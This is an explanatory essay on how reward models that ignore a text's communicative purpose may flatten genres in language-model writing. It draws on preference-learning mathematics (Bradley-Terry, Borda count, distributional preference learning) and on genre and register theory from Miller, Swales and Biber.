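# Purpose-Blind Reward Models and the Flattening of Communicative Genres

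## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to ignore purpose?

A reward model scores the quality of a response to a request. Developers fit it to human or machine preferences and then use its scores to train a language model, so the qualities that earn high scores become more common in the language model's writing. People ask language models for eulogies, lab reports, complaint letters and product recall notices, and a quality that suits one of these can spoil another. If a reward model scores text without regard to what the text is for, training on its scores could push all these genres toward a single style.

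The *communicative purpose* of a text is what its writer wants it to do for a given reader in a given situation. A *genre*, such as the eulogy, is a recognised kind of text whose conventions serve shared purposes. A *register* is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. *Genre flattening* means that the stylistic differences between genres shrink.

### From comparisons to a trained model

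A language model begins as a *base model*, which developers train only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the classic procedure for training it further into three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow requests, largely from example answers. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person (or, often now, another language model) picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and they fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model, now called the *policy*, writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy toward the responses that scored well. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, which is why its effect on genre is worth examining.

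Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The chance that an annotator prefers the first response depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

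In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note that the comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant, so adding five points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. They also prove that when no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' choices, the fit gives the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear often in the data. Both results are conditional on $x$, so the scores don't separately represent anything that influenced the annotators but is absent from $x$.

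The policy does not simply chase the score. In the standard objective, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement less. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. If one response scores a point higher than another, this multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 20 when $\beta = 3$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an error that looks minor in the reward model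 can become a large one in the policy.

### Scalar models, generative models and judges

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the scorers now in use into three families.

A *scalar reward model* is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. *RRC* (2026), a paper on turning written judgments into training rewards, describes the usual method, which is to join the prompt and response into one input, run the model on it, and map the final internal representation to a score. These models take little compute to run, but their output doesn't explain why one response scored higher than another.

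Developers train a *generative reward model* to write out a judgment in ordinary language before it commits to a preference. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that has had no such training and works from instructions alone. Definitions vary between authors. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) counts judges as a type of generative model and adds an *implicit* type, in which developers train the policy directly on the comparisons without building a separate scorer.

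Anyone can read a judge's criteria in its prompt, but a scalar model's criteria are in its weights and can only be found by testing it. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The list does not include fitness for a particular reader or occasion. The judge must also favour the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, however, so a purpose that the user spells out could still count.

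### One request, three good answers

Suppose someone types "write something about the road closure", and a language model produces three candidates.

- **The notice.** The Council gives notice that it will close Mill Lane to all vehicles between Church Street and the bridge from 08:00 on 3 March until 17:00 on 7 March, in order to replace a water main.
- **The note.** Hi all, the council's digging up Mill Lane from the 3rd to the 7th, so no cars past Church Street. We've room for two on our drive if anyone's stuck!
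- **The summary.** Four neutral bullet points: the stretch of road, the start, the end, the reason.

Nothing in the request settles which is best. The situation does.

| Who is asking, and why | Best response | Trouble with the others |
|---|---|---|
| A council officer who has to give formal notice | The notice | The note leaves out the hours, and the summary names no authority |
| A resident who wants the neighbours to move their cars in time | The note | Both of the others sound like an institution, and neither offers help |
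| A dispatcher who has to reroute delivery vans | The summary | The times are buried in sentences |

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen that applies here. A value judgment is "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They suspect that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons put to annotators are non-basic, because another fact about the user would reverse the answer.

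Some researchers who work on preference data don't treat such differences as part of quality. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on which pairs of responses make good training material, counts helpfulness, correctness and instruction following among the relevant differences between two responses, and "writing style", "tone" and "casual or formal" among the irrelevant ones. That seems right for a question about the boiling point of ethanol, but for Mill Lane it discards most of what separates the three candidates, since they all carry roughly the same facts.

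A scorer that ranks the summary first, the notice second and the note third, whoever is asking, picks the right response only for the dispatcher, or one time in three. Any other fixed ranking does equally well. It also gets exactly half of the pairs right. Between the notice and the note, for example, it always picks the notice, which is correct for either the officer or the resident but never for both. With $N$ responses, each right for one purpose, a fixed ranking puts the right response first $1/N$ of the time (this rate is the *best-of-N accuracy*) and gets 50% of the pairs right. Zhou and Li's benchmark has four responses to each task and a tailored prompt for each response, so a scorer with a fixed ranking would get a best-of-N accuracy of 25% and a pairwise accuracy of 50%.

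### Three forms of purpose-blindness

A scorer is *purpose-blind* if its ranking of responses does not change when the purpose changes. The definition concerns rankings because raising or lowering all the scores by the same amount does not affect how the responses compare. A reward model could score all three Mill Lane texts two points lower when the officer asks than when the dispatcher asks and still be purpose-blind. To change the ranking, purpose has to change the gaps between the responses' scores. This can fail to happen in three ways.

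A **response-only scorer** takes only the response as input. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes one. Each item in its training corpus contains a writing instruction, an AI draft and an expert's edit of that draft, but the scalar version of the model learns to predict a quality score between 1 and 10 from a single paragraph, without the instruction. Changing the instruction would therefore not change the scores such a model gives the three Mill Lane texts. The omission probably does little harm in the model's intended job, which is telling a polished paragraph of fiction or non-fiction from a clumsy draft of the same paragraph.

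Most reward models are not like this, because the prompt is part of their input and clearly affects the score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses from a standard rating set, each under its own prompt and under four other prompts chosen at random. Across six widely used reward models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under their own prompt, where chance would give 20%. A random wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. A prompt for a related but different task lowered it by less, 1.08 to 2.55. So these models' scores do depend on whether a response belongs to its prompt. But the experiment changes the task while keeping the response fixed, and a model could pass it by matching subject matter alone. That would not be enough to tell the three Mill Lane texts apart, since they are all about the road closure.

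There is also evidence that a scorer can receive the prompt and rank responses almost as if it had not. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the input to scorers trained to recognise correct mathematical reasoning. This changed the rankings less than any other alteration they compared. When one of these scorers picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Yet replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores considerably, so the scorer was processing the question when it had one. Deleting the question probably matters little because a worked solution repeats most of the problem it solves. The figures for mathematics may not hold for letters and notices, but something similar could happen there. A formal notice is recognisable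 from its text alone, so a scorer can rate it highly *as a notice* without checking whether the user wanted one.

**Unstated purpose.** In this form the scorer receives the prompt, but the prompt does not state the purpose, as with "write something about the road closure". *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" and finds that standard benchmark datasets are full of similar queries. Pitis and colleagues treat every prompt as a partial specification of the user's intent. Annotators have to infer the rest, and two annotators may infer different things. The paper cites agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65% and offers unstated context as one explanation. This is hardly a fault in the reward model, because the officer, the resident and the dispatcher have typed the same words. A scorer given only those words must return the same scores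 to all three, even if it predicts the average annotator perfectly. It has learned some blend of the purposes that annotators had in mind.

**Underweighted purpose.** The prompt states the purpose, but the scorer gives it too little weight. Zhou and Li describe a case with two prompts about defining "armed robbery". One asks for a precise legal definition, which calls for a terse, highly formal response. The other asks for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop, which calls for a long, casual one. A scorer that ranks the legal definition first for both prompts has failed to use the purpose stated in the second. Underweighting comes in degrees, since a stated purpose may narrow the gap between two responses' scores without closing it. Pitis and colleagues tested for it with more than 20,000 synthetic examples, paired so that the better response under one context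 is the worse one under another. The preference models they tested did better with the context than without it, but still did not fully account for it.

The same authors have an inequality that keeps an unstated purpose apart from an underweighted one. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true advantage of one response over another when the real context is $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the scorer's estimate of that advantage when it has $c$ to work with, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the scorer assumes when nobody supplies one. Then

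$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the scorer is given the true purpose. The second is the error added by assuming the wrong purpose. If a scorer judges well for the officer once it is given the officer's purpose, the first term is small and the remedy is to state the purpose in the prompt. If a scorer gives purpose no weight, a wrong assumption changes nothing, so the second term is zero and the first term accounts for all the error, which longer prompts will not reduce.

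Since most reward models do take the prompt as input, unstated and underweighted purposes are the live questions.

### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about reward models and genre joins three claims, and each could be true without the others.

One claim is that reward models neglect purpose. We can test this without a policy by holding a set of responses fixed, changing the purpose, and checking whether the reward model's ranking changes as it should.

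Another complaint is that model writing is flattened, meaning that a model's notices and neighbourly notes differ from each other less than people's do. Testing this requires a comparison with human writing. If a model makes its notices and notes wordier by the same amount, its style has changed without bringing the two genres closer together. If all its notes sound alike but nothing like its notices, it has lost variety within a genre, which is a different complaint.

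The last claim is that neglect in the reward model causes flatness in the policy. This could be false even if the first two claims are true. The example answers that teach a model to follow requests might already be written in one voice, and preference training might add little to that. Or the reward model might neglect purpose badly, but the KL penalty might keep the policy close enough to its starting point to preserve the differences it began with. Testing the causal claim requires comparing the same model before and after preference training or, better, training two policies that differ only in the reward.

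## What does genre theory say about good writing?

Ignoring purpose is a flaw in a reward model only if the quality of a text depends on its purpose. Research in rhetoric and linguistics on how texts relate to their purposes gives good reason to think it does. But these scholars mostly set out to describe and classify texts, not to grade them, so a claim about quality needs an argument that their theories don't supply.

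### Genres as responses to recurring situations

The rhetorician Carolyn Miller used genre theory to explain why environmental impact statements failed. Under a 1969 law, US federal agencies had to write one for every major action that would significantly affect the environment. In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, Miller recounts that agencies had produced 10,000 statements by 1975 and faced 938 lawsuits under the law by the end of 1977. Critics complained that the statements were too long and full of uninterpreted data, but also that they lacked the detail needed for a decision. Although the statements shared a title, a legal function and a similar form, Miller concluded that they were not a genre, because their scientific, legal and administrative parts did not combine into anything readers could recognise as a meaningful action.

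Miller's 1984 article "Genre as Social Action" defines a genre as a typified response to a recurrent situation. A situation recurs when people treat a new event as another case of something familiar. When someone dies, for example, friends feel that they ought to write to the family, and the condolence letter has become the standard response. The letter connects the writer's private intention with a need that other people also recognise, which rhetoricians call an *exigence*.

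On this view, a text's genre depends on more than its form. Miller and a student, Dawn Shepherd, later compared personal blogs with blogs about public affairs. Both kinds had links, comments and short dated entries, newest first. But personal bloggers wrote to disclose and explore themselves, while public-affairs bloggers wrote to take part in politics. Miller and Shepherd concluded that the blog is a medium that can carry several genres.

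Miller also separates the action from its consequences. A condolence letter offers condolence even if it doesn't comfort the recipient. One reader's reaction, including that of an annotator who was never in the situation, is therefore imperfect evidence of whether a text did its job.

### Purposes and moves

The linguist John Swales made purpose the main criterion for genre. In *Genre Analysis* (1990), he defines a genre as a class of communicative events that share a set of communicative purposes (quoted in Schneider, 2014, *Genre defined, a quote from John Swales*). Expert members of a community recognise these purposes, which give the genre a rationale that shapes the structure of the text and "influences and constrains choice of content and style". *Genre in Linguistic Traditions*, a textbook chapter on Swales's school, explains that a text can be a more or less prototypical example of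 its genre, depending on how well it matches the expected purpose, structure, style and audience.

Swales divided texts into *moves*, which are stretches of text that each do one main job. His best-known analysis finds three moves in the introductions to research articles. UMass' *Typical Research Genre Structure* lists the steps available within each. Here they are with an invented introduction to a paper on buses:

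1. **Establishing a territory.** The writer claims that the topic is important, generalises about it, reviews earlier research, or does some combination of these. *Road closures are a major cause of late buses. Several researchers have measured the delays on closed streets.*
2. **Establishing a niche.** The writer disputes earlier work, points out a gap in it, raises a question or extends a line of research. *Less attention has gone to the streets that take the diverted traffic.*
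3. **Occupying the niche.** The writer states the purpose of the study or announces what it did, then may give the main findings and outline the article. *We timed buses on 40 diversion routes and found that journeys took a third longer. Section 2 describes the routes.*

Each move answers a question a busy researcher has before reading on. Without the second move, the reader would learn what the study did but not why anyone needed it. The purpose also shapes small choices of wording. In the review of earlier research, Swales looked at whether writers name a researcher in the sentence or in brackets, and how often they use reporting verbs such as "show" and "claim".

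The same moves would work badly in a council's notice about Mill Lane, because drivers would have to read about the growing scholarly interest in road closures before learning that the lane was closed.

### How linguists measure the differences

Unlike moves, grammatical features are easy to count automatically. The linguist Douglas Biber built a method on these counts, and researchers have since used it to compare model writing with human writing.

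Biber distinguishes three ways of looking at a text. Studying its *register* means looking for features that occur throughout the text and suit the situation, such as the many nouns in a scientific article. Studying its *genre* means looking at the conventions that organise the whole text, some of which occur only once, such as "Dear Sir" at the top of a letter. Studying its *style* means looking at features that also occur throughout the text but reflect the taste of an author or period more than the demands of the situation. A language model could get one of the three wrong and not the others. For instance, it might follow the genre conventions of a letter, with the right greeting and sign-off, but write the body in the register of a report.

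Biber's method, *multidimensional analysis*, measures register. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes the original 1988 study, which covered a wide range of spoken and written English. A program counted 67 features in each text, including contractions, past tense verbs and prepositions. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then identified groups of features whose frequencies vary together across texts. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few nouns, so these features are placed on the same scale, or *dimension*. The last step was to work out by reading what the features in each group have in common.

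A text's score on a dimension is a sum. If $f_i$ is the rate of feature $i$ in the text, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the whole collection, then

$$D = \sum_{i \in P} \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - \sum_{j \in N} \frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $P$ is the set of features that define the positive end of the scale and $N$ is the set that defines the negative end. A text whose rate of contractions is two standard deviations above average gets two points for contractions on the first dimension. If its rate of nouns is one standard deviation above average, it loses a point.

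The 1988 study produced six dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical features of high-scoring texts | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved versus informational production | Contractions, "I" and "you", verbs such as "think" | Conversation | Official documents |
| 2. Narrative versus non-narrative concerns | Past tense, "he" and "she", verbs such as "say" | Fiction | Broadcasts |
| 3. Explicit versus situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses, nouns made from verbs | Official documents | Broadcasts |
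| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "Should", "will", "if" clauses | Professional letters | Broadcasts |
| 5. Abstract versus non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" | Academic prose | Conversation |
| 6. Elaborating information in real time | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" | Prepared speeches | Fiction |

The neighbour's note and the council's notice, two of the Mill Lane texts from the previous section, differ on the first dimension. The note has three contractions ("council's", "we've", "anyone's"), two first-person pronouns and an indefinite pronoun in 30 words, while the notice has none of these in 36. About a third of the notice's words are nouns, compared with about a quarter of the note's. Prepositions don't fit the pattern, since they make up about one word in six of both texts. The texts are too short to score reliably, but the note leans toward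 the involved end and the notice toward the informational end.

The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* explains why the involved features go together. Pronouns such as "you" address the other person directly, questions ask for a reaction, and shortened forms make the content less explicit.

Registers differ greatly on the first dimension. Face-to-face conversation averages about +35, personal letters about +20, professional letters a little below zero, and academic prose about −15. Register accounts for 84% of the variation in scores.

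Similar dimensions appear in other languages. Biber and Egbert report that contrasts between "oral" and "literate" language and between narrative and non-narrative language recur in studies of Spanish, Korean, Somali and Czech. Costa and Berber Sardinha, in *Dimensions of Register Variation in Contemporary German*, analysed more than 3,000 texts from 52 varieties of German and found an involved-versus-informational dimension. So the first dimension is probably not just a habit of English writers. However, the names of the dimensions are based on the assumption that features occur together because they serve the same communicative function, while the statistics show only that they occur together.

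### From purpose to quality

None of this work ranks one kind of text above another. A personal letter is not better than an academic article because it scores 35 points higher on the first dimension. The argument that quality depends on purpose goes like this:

1. A text in a genre is an attempt to do something for a reader in a certain kind of situation.
2. Other things being equal, a text is better if it does that thing better.
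3. Features such as headings, contractions and technical terms help or hinder by affecting the reader, and the same feature can affect readers differently in different situations.
4. So the same feature can improve one text and damage another, and no fixed ranking of features is right for every purpose.

Section headings suit some genres better than others. Devitt (2000), a genre theorist, points out that people divide lab reports into sections to help readers find the information they need. A chemist who wants to repeat an experiment can go straight to the methods. A widow reading a condolence letter wants to hear from someone who knew her husband, not to look up information. Headings such as "Background", "Qualities of the deceased" and "Next steps" would suggest to her that the writer was filling in a form.

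Genre research supports the third premise most directly. Biber's figures show that skilled writers don't settle near one level of involvement, though we would expect them to if one level were best for all writing. Some of the spread comes not from purpose but from the fact that speakers have to produce language in real time, while writers can revise. But people can revise both personal and professional letters, and these still differ by more than 20 points. Differences in purpose and in the relationship between writer and reader explain that gap much better than the ability to revise does.

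Swales's theory describes what makes a text prototypical of its genre, but a prototypical text need not be good. A condolence letter copied from a book of model letters may meet every expectation of the genre and still be a poor letter. According to *Genre in Linguistic Traditions*, critics of Swales's school similarly worry that students who learn lists of conventions can reproduce a genre's features without being able to adapt them to an actual situation. A scorer that rewarded texts for containing the usual features of their genre would have the same weakness. It might keep genres distinct from one another while making every condolence letter alike.

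The second premise also has a limit. Fitness for purpose is one part of quality, and a text can have it and still be dishonest or harmful. A fraudulent invoice, for example, may suit its writer's purpose perfectly. Some critics ask whose interests a genre serves and whom it excludes.

### Are some virtues universal?

Someone could reply that every text should be accurate and free of clichés, whatever its purpose, so perhaps a scorer could ignore purpose and reward these qualities.

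Accuracy is the stronger candidate, since giving the wrong week is a mistake in both the notice and the note. But purpose still determines how precise each must be. The notice has to say that the closure starts at 08:00, while the note can say "from the 3rd". Fiction can invent a road closure.

The advice to avoid clichés doesn't apply to every genre. "I'm so sorry for your loss" is a cliché, but many bereaved people are glad to get it. Lawyers reuse stock wording because courts have already settled what it means. The rules of sentence structure also depend on the genre. "So no cars past Church Street" has no verb, which is fine in a note to neighbours but would look careless in a formal notice.

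Still, the objection is partly right. Contradicting yourself or misstating the facts spoils most texts that inform people, whatever else those texts are for. We can make room for this by splitting the quality of text $y$ for purpose $p$ into two parts:

$$q_p(y) = u(y) + v_p(y)$$

Here $u(y)$ covers virtues that count the same for every purpose, and $v_p(y)$ covers fitness for this one. This is a simplification, since accuracy matters more for some purposes than others, but it shows when purpose changes the ranking. Text $y_1$ is better than text $y_2$ for purpose $p$ when

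$$\left[u(y_1) - u(y_2)\right] + \left[v_p(y_1) - v_p(y_2)\right] > 0$$

If the note gives the wrong week, the first bracket may be so large that the notice is the better choice even for the resident who wants to warn the neighbours. A scorer with no information about purpose would get that comparison right. The response-only writing scorer in the previous section can also work without that information, because a draft and its edited version share a purpose. But if the note and the notice are both accurate and competently written, the first bracket is close to zero, and which one is better depends on the purpose.

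This suggests that ignoring purpose does the most damage when all the candidate responses are good. As language models make fewer obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining differences between their responses will probably come from how well each one fits its purpose.

### Purposes can be multiple, hidden or disputed

A more awkward objection came from Swales's own school. In *Communicative Purpose as Genre Determinant* (1999), Inger Askehave described difficulties with classifying texts by their purpose. In *Genre Identification and Communicative Purpose* (2001), she and Swales conceded that purposes had turned out to be multiple, variable and "generally hard to get at". This undermined Swales's 1990 approach of using purpose to decide which genre a text belongs to.

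A genre can have several purposes, and institutions don't acknowledge all of them. Swales later studied humour in dissertation defences, where the official purpose is for examiners to test a doctoral candidate's work. Jokes serve that purpose indirectly by keeping the atmosphere friendly and helping everyone get through the test, though official rules wouldn't mention them. Another linguist, Vijay Bhatia, noted that experts often use a genre's conventions to pursue private intentions while appearing to do only what the genre allows.

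Askehave and Swales recommended that analysts keep using purpose to study genres, but revise their first guess about a text's purpose based on what they find when they study the text in its setting. Askehave and Swales called this "repurposing" the genre.

Their concession weakens the case for classifying texts by purpose more than it weakens the claim about quality. A text can be good for several purposes at once, and a reader can judge how well it balances them. We can see that a bulleted list of the groom's achievements would serve a wedding toast badly, even if we don't know which genre the toast belongs to or whether it has one purpose or four.

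Disputed purposes are harder to deal with because there may be no single best text. Readers of environmental impact statements, for example, wanted different things from the same document, and a version that pleased the scientists might have annoyed the officials. This is a reason to doubt any scorer that confidently picks one best text, and it doesn't support applying the same ranking to every reader.

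The objection also shows that scoring can become circular. A scorer that infers the purpose from the response, then judges the response by that purpose, may rate the notice and the note equally excellent. The purpose therefore has to come from outside the response. Bhatia's procedure for analysing a genre begins with the situation in which people use the text and ends by checking the findings with a specialist who works in that setting.

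### Genres change, and writers break them on purpose

Miller wrote in 1984 that genres "change, evolve, and decay". Blogs changed so fast that Miller and Shepherd's first study of them, published in 2004, was out of date before it appeared. Writers also depart from conventions deliberately. The linguist Sunny Hyon found playful and inventive passages in the reports universities write when deciding whether to promote or keep a member of staff. The playfulness may have added unofficial purposes to the reports, but it did not overturn their official one.

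These cases would refute the view that a good text follows the rules of its genre, but not the view that a good text achieves its purpose, because breaking a convention is sometimes the best way to do that. A eulogy that opens with a joke may bring a grieving family together, but the same joke could be a disaster at another funeral. Conventions are evidence of what has worked for readers in the past. If a scorer uses preferences collected a few years ago, they may reflect conventions that readers have since dropped.

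### What this requires of a scorer

Even given these objections, which of two competent texts is better often depends on the writer's purpose, audience and situation. Some faults make a text worse in almost any situation, and following a genre's conventions is neither necessary nor sufficient for quality.

To account for genre, a scorer has to infer the purpose of a text from the request and its setting, and weight each feature accordingly. Some features have to count in opposite directions in different genres. For example, headings should raise the score of a lab report and lower the score of a condolence letter. A scorer that gives headings the same bonus everywhere cannot do this, even if it gives condolence letters lower scores overall. A wrong date should still lower the score in both genres.

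If the request leaves the purpose open, or if readers disagree about it, the scorer should be less confident and give the competing responses similar scores. For "write something about the road closure", a large gap between the scores for the notice and the note would mean that the scores relied on a purpose nobody had specified.

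## Why would a purpose-blind score favour one style?

A scorer that ignores purpose could favour any style, not just a bland one; it could always rank the most formal text first, for example. But two mathematical results suggest that it will often score a compromise between genres highest, and that training can then spread this compromise into genres where it doesn't belong. The first result concerns what a reward model learns from raters who had different purposes in mind, and the second concerns how a policy changes when one style gets a bonus.

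### Averaging over purposes

Suppose raters compare the three Mill Lane texts as answers to "write something about the road closure". The notice is formal, the note is casual and the summary is neutral. The raters can't tell from the prompt who is asking, so they guess, and their guesses differ.

| Share of raters | What they assume the text is | Their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | A legal notice | Formal, neutral, casual |
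| 40% | A friendly note | Casual, neutral, formal |
| 20% | A handout | Neutral first, the other two tied |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Their examples include who the rater is and which of several criteria the rater applied. A purpose that the rater assumed but nobody recorded is also hidden context. Siththaranjan et al. prove that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule.

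With three options, each voter gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the last, and tied options share their points equally. The average points per rater are:

$$\text{neutral: } 0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$$
$$\text{formal: } 0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$
$$\text{casual: } 0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

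The neutral text wins, although only 20% of the raters like it best.

We get the same totals by adding up each text's win rates against the others. The neutral text beats the formal one for everyone except the legal-notice raters, or 60% of the time, and beats the casual one equally often, for a total of 1.2. The formal text beats the neutral one 40% of the time and the casual one 50% of the time, for a total of 0.9.

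This second way of counting is the key to the proof. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument, which starts from the fact that at this point every response $y$ satisfies

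$$\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula for turning a lead of $t$ points into a chance of winning. The left side is the Borda count. The right side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict. Now add one half to both sides, to stand for a comparison of $y$ with itself. The right side becomes the same function of $r(y)$ for every response, and this function always rises as $r(y)$ rises. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

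In the example, the fitted score of the neutral text is about 0.41 points above the other two, since $\sigma(0.41)$ is about 60%. These scores reproduce all three win rates exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a perfect fit is possible whenever each response can be given a weight so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two weights. Here weights of 3, 2 and 2 meet this condition. A developer who checked the fit would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the data come from three groups with incompatible purposes.

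### How a compromise beats the favourites

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with deep but narrow support. The classic objection is that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some voters love and others hate. A well-made formal notice is distinctive in this sense, because it is ideal for the council officer and wrong for the neighbour.

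Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect in a synthetic experiment where the options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth its own value, while an option $a$ of 0.8 or more is worth $2a$ half the time and nothing the other half, depending on hidden context. Every option is therefore worth its own value on average, and the best options are those near 1. But an option just below 0.8 wins about 89% of its comparisons, while an option at 0.9 wins only 50%. Ordinary preference training produced scores that closely followed these win rates and departed from the average values.

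The same researchers prove that Bradley-Terry training does rank options by their average value if hidden context adds random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual kinds of noise. A rater's mood might come close to meeting this condition, but an assumed purpose doesn't, because it raises the value of the formal text while lowering that of the casual one.

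Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a few users badly need the information. The reward model learns to score responses that mention the grant low, even though mentioning it would do more good on average. The council officer could be in the same position. A resident can warn the neighbours with a slightly stiff text, but an officer may not be able to give legal notice with a chatty one, and their preferences count equally.

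Under Borda count, an option can lose even when a majority ranks it first, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out in a review of the links between training objectives and voting rules. If the shares in the example were 52% legal notice, 28% friendly note and 20% handout, the formal text would be the first choice of most raters and would win a direct vote against either rival. But its Borda count would be 1.14, while the neutral text would still get 1.2 because hardly anyone puts it last.

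The neutral text wins here only because the comparison includes a casual text, which it beats. Without the casual draft, the raters would have preferred the formal text to the neutral one by 52% to 48%. So the style that a reward model favours depends partly on which drafts the raters compared. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, in which near-duplicates of one answer can change the scores of the others. This is likely to happen often because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours.

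Developers often replace the raters' split votes with the majority's choice before training. The fitted scores then follow a different voting rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The neutral text still comes first in the original 40-40-20 example because it wins both of its contests. Replacing the votes also hides how close they were, since a 60% win becomes a 100% win, and the neutral text's lead can grow until something else in the training limits it.

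*Maximal lotteries* choose a probability distribution over responses, so they can spread the probability when majorities contradict one another. But if one option beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. In this example, that option is the neutral text. None of these rules receives the purpose, so none can give the officer and the resident different texts.

Asking raters for more than a single choice would preserve some of the lost information. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could accept any number of three responses. They accepted only one in 28.0% of cases, two in 43.6% and all three in 26.5%. Forcing raters to choose one winner discards the other acceptable responses. It also makes indifference look the same as conflict. The formal and casual texts in the example tie at 50% because two groups want opposite things, but they would also tie if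 nobody cared. Halpern and colleagues report that telling these cases apart takes more than one comparison per rater, and that two are enough under mild conditions.

### Learning a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is *distributional preference learning*. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and training fits them to the raters' choices through

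$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and predicts the probability of each. Neither version is meant to express uncertainty from having too little data. The range should remain even with unlimited comparisons, as long as the context stays hidden.

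To summarise how much the context matters across a dataset, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within responses}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that hidden context made no difference. The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The mean-and-deviation version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two together. The lower value for the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture of two standards, although the researchers did not tell the model which standard applied to each comparison.

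They also made scoring more cautious by judging each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 13% of the time under the cautious scoring. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

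This caution makes sense for harmful answers, but it would make the genre problem worse. Suppose each Mill Lane text is worth as much to a rater as the points that rater gave it. The neutral text is worth 1 or 2 points to everyone, while the formal and casual texts are each worth nothing to 40% of the raters. The neutral text's average is 0.3 points higher, but its lowest score is a full point higher. A scorer that avoids risk would therefore favour it more strongly than one that uses the average.

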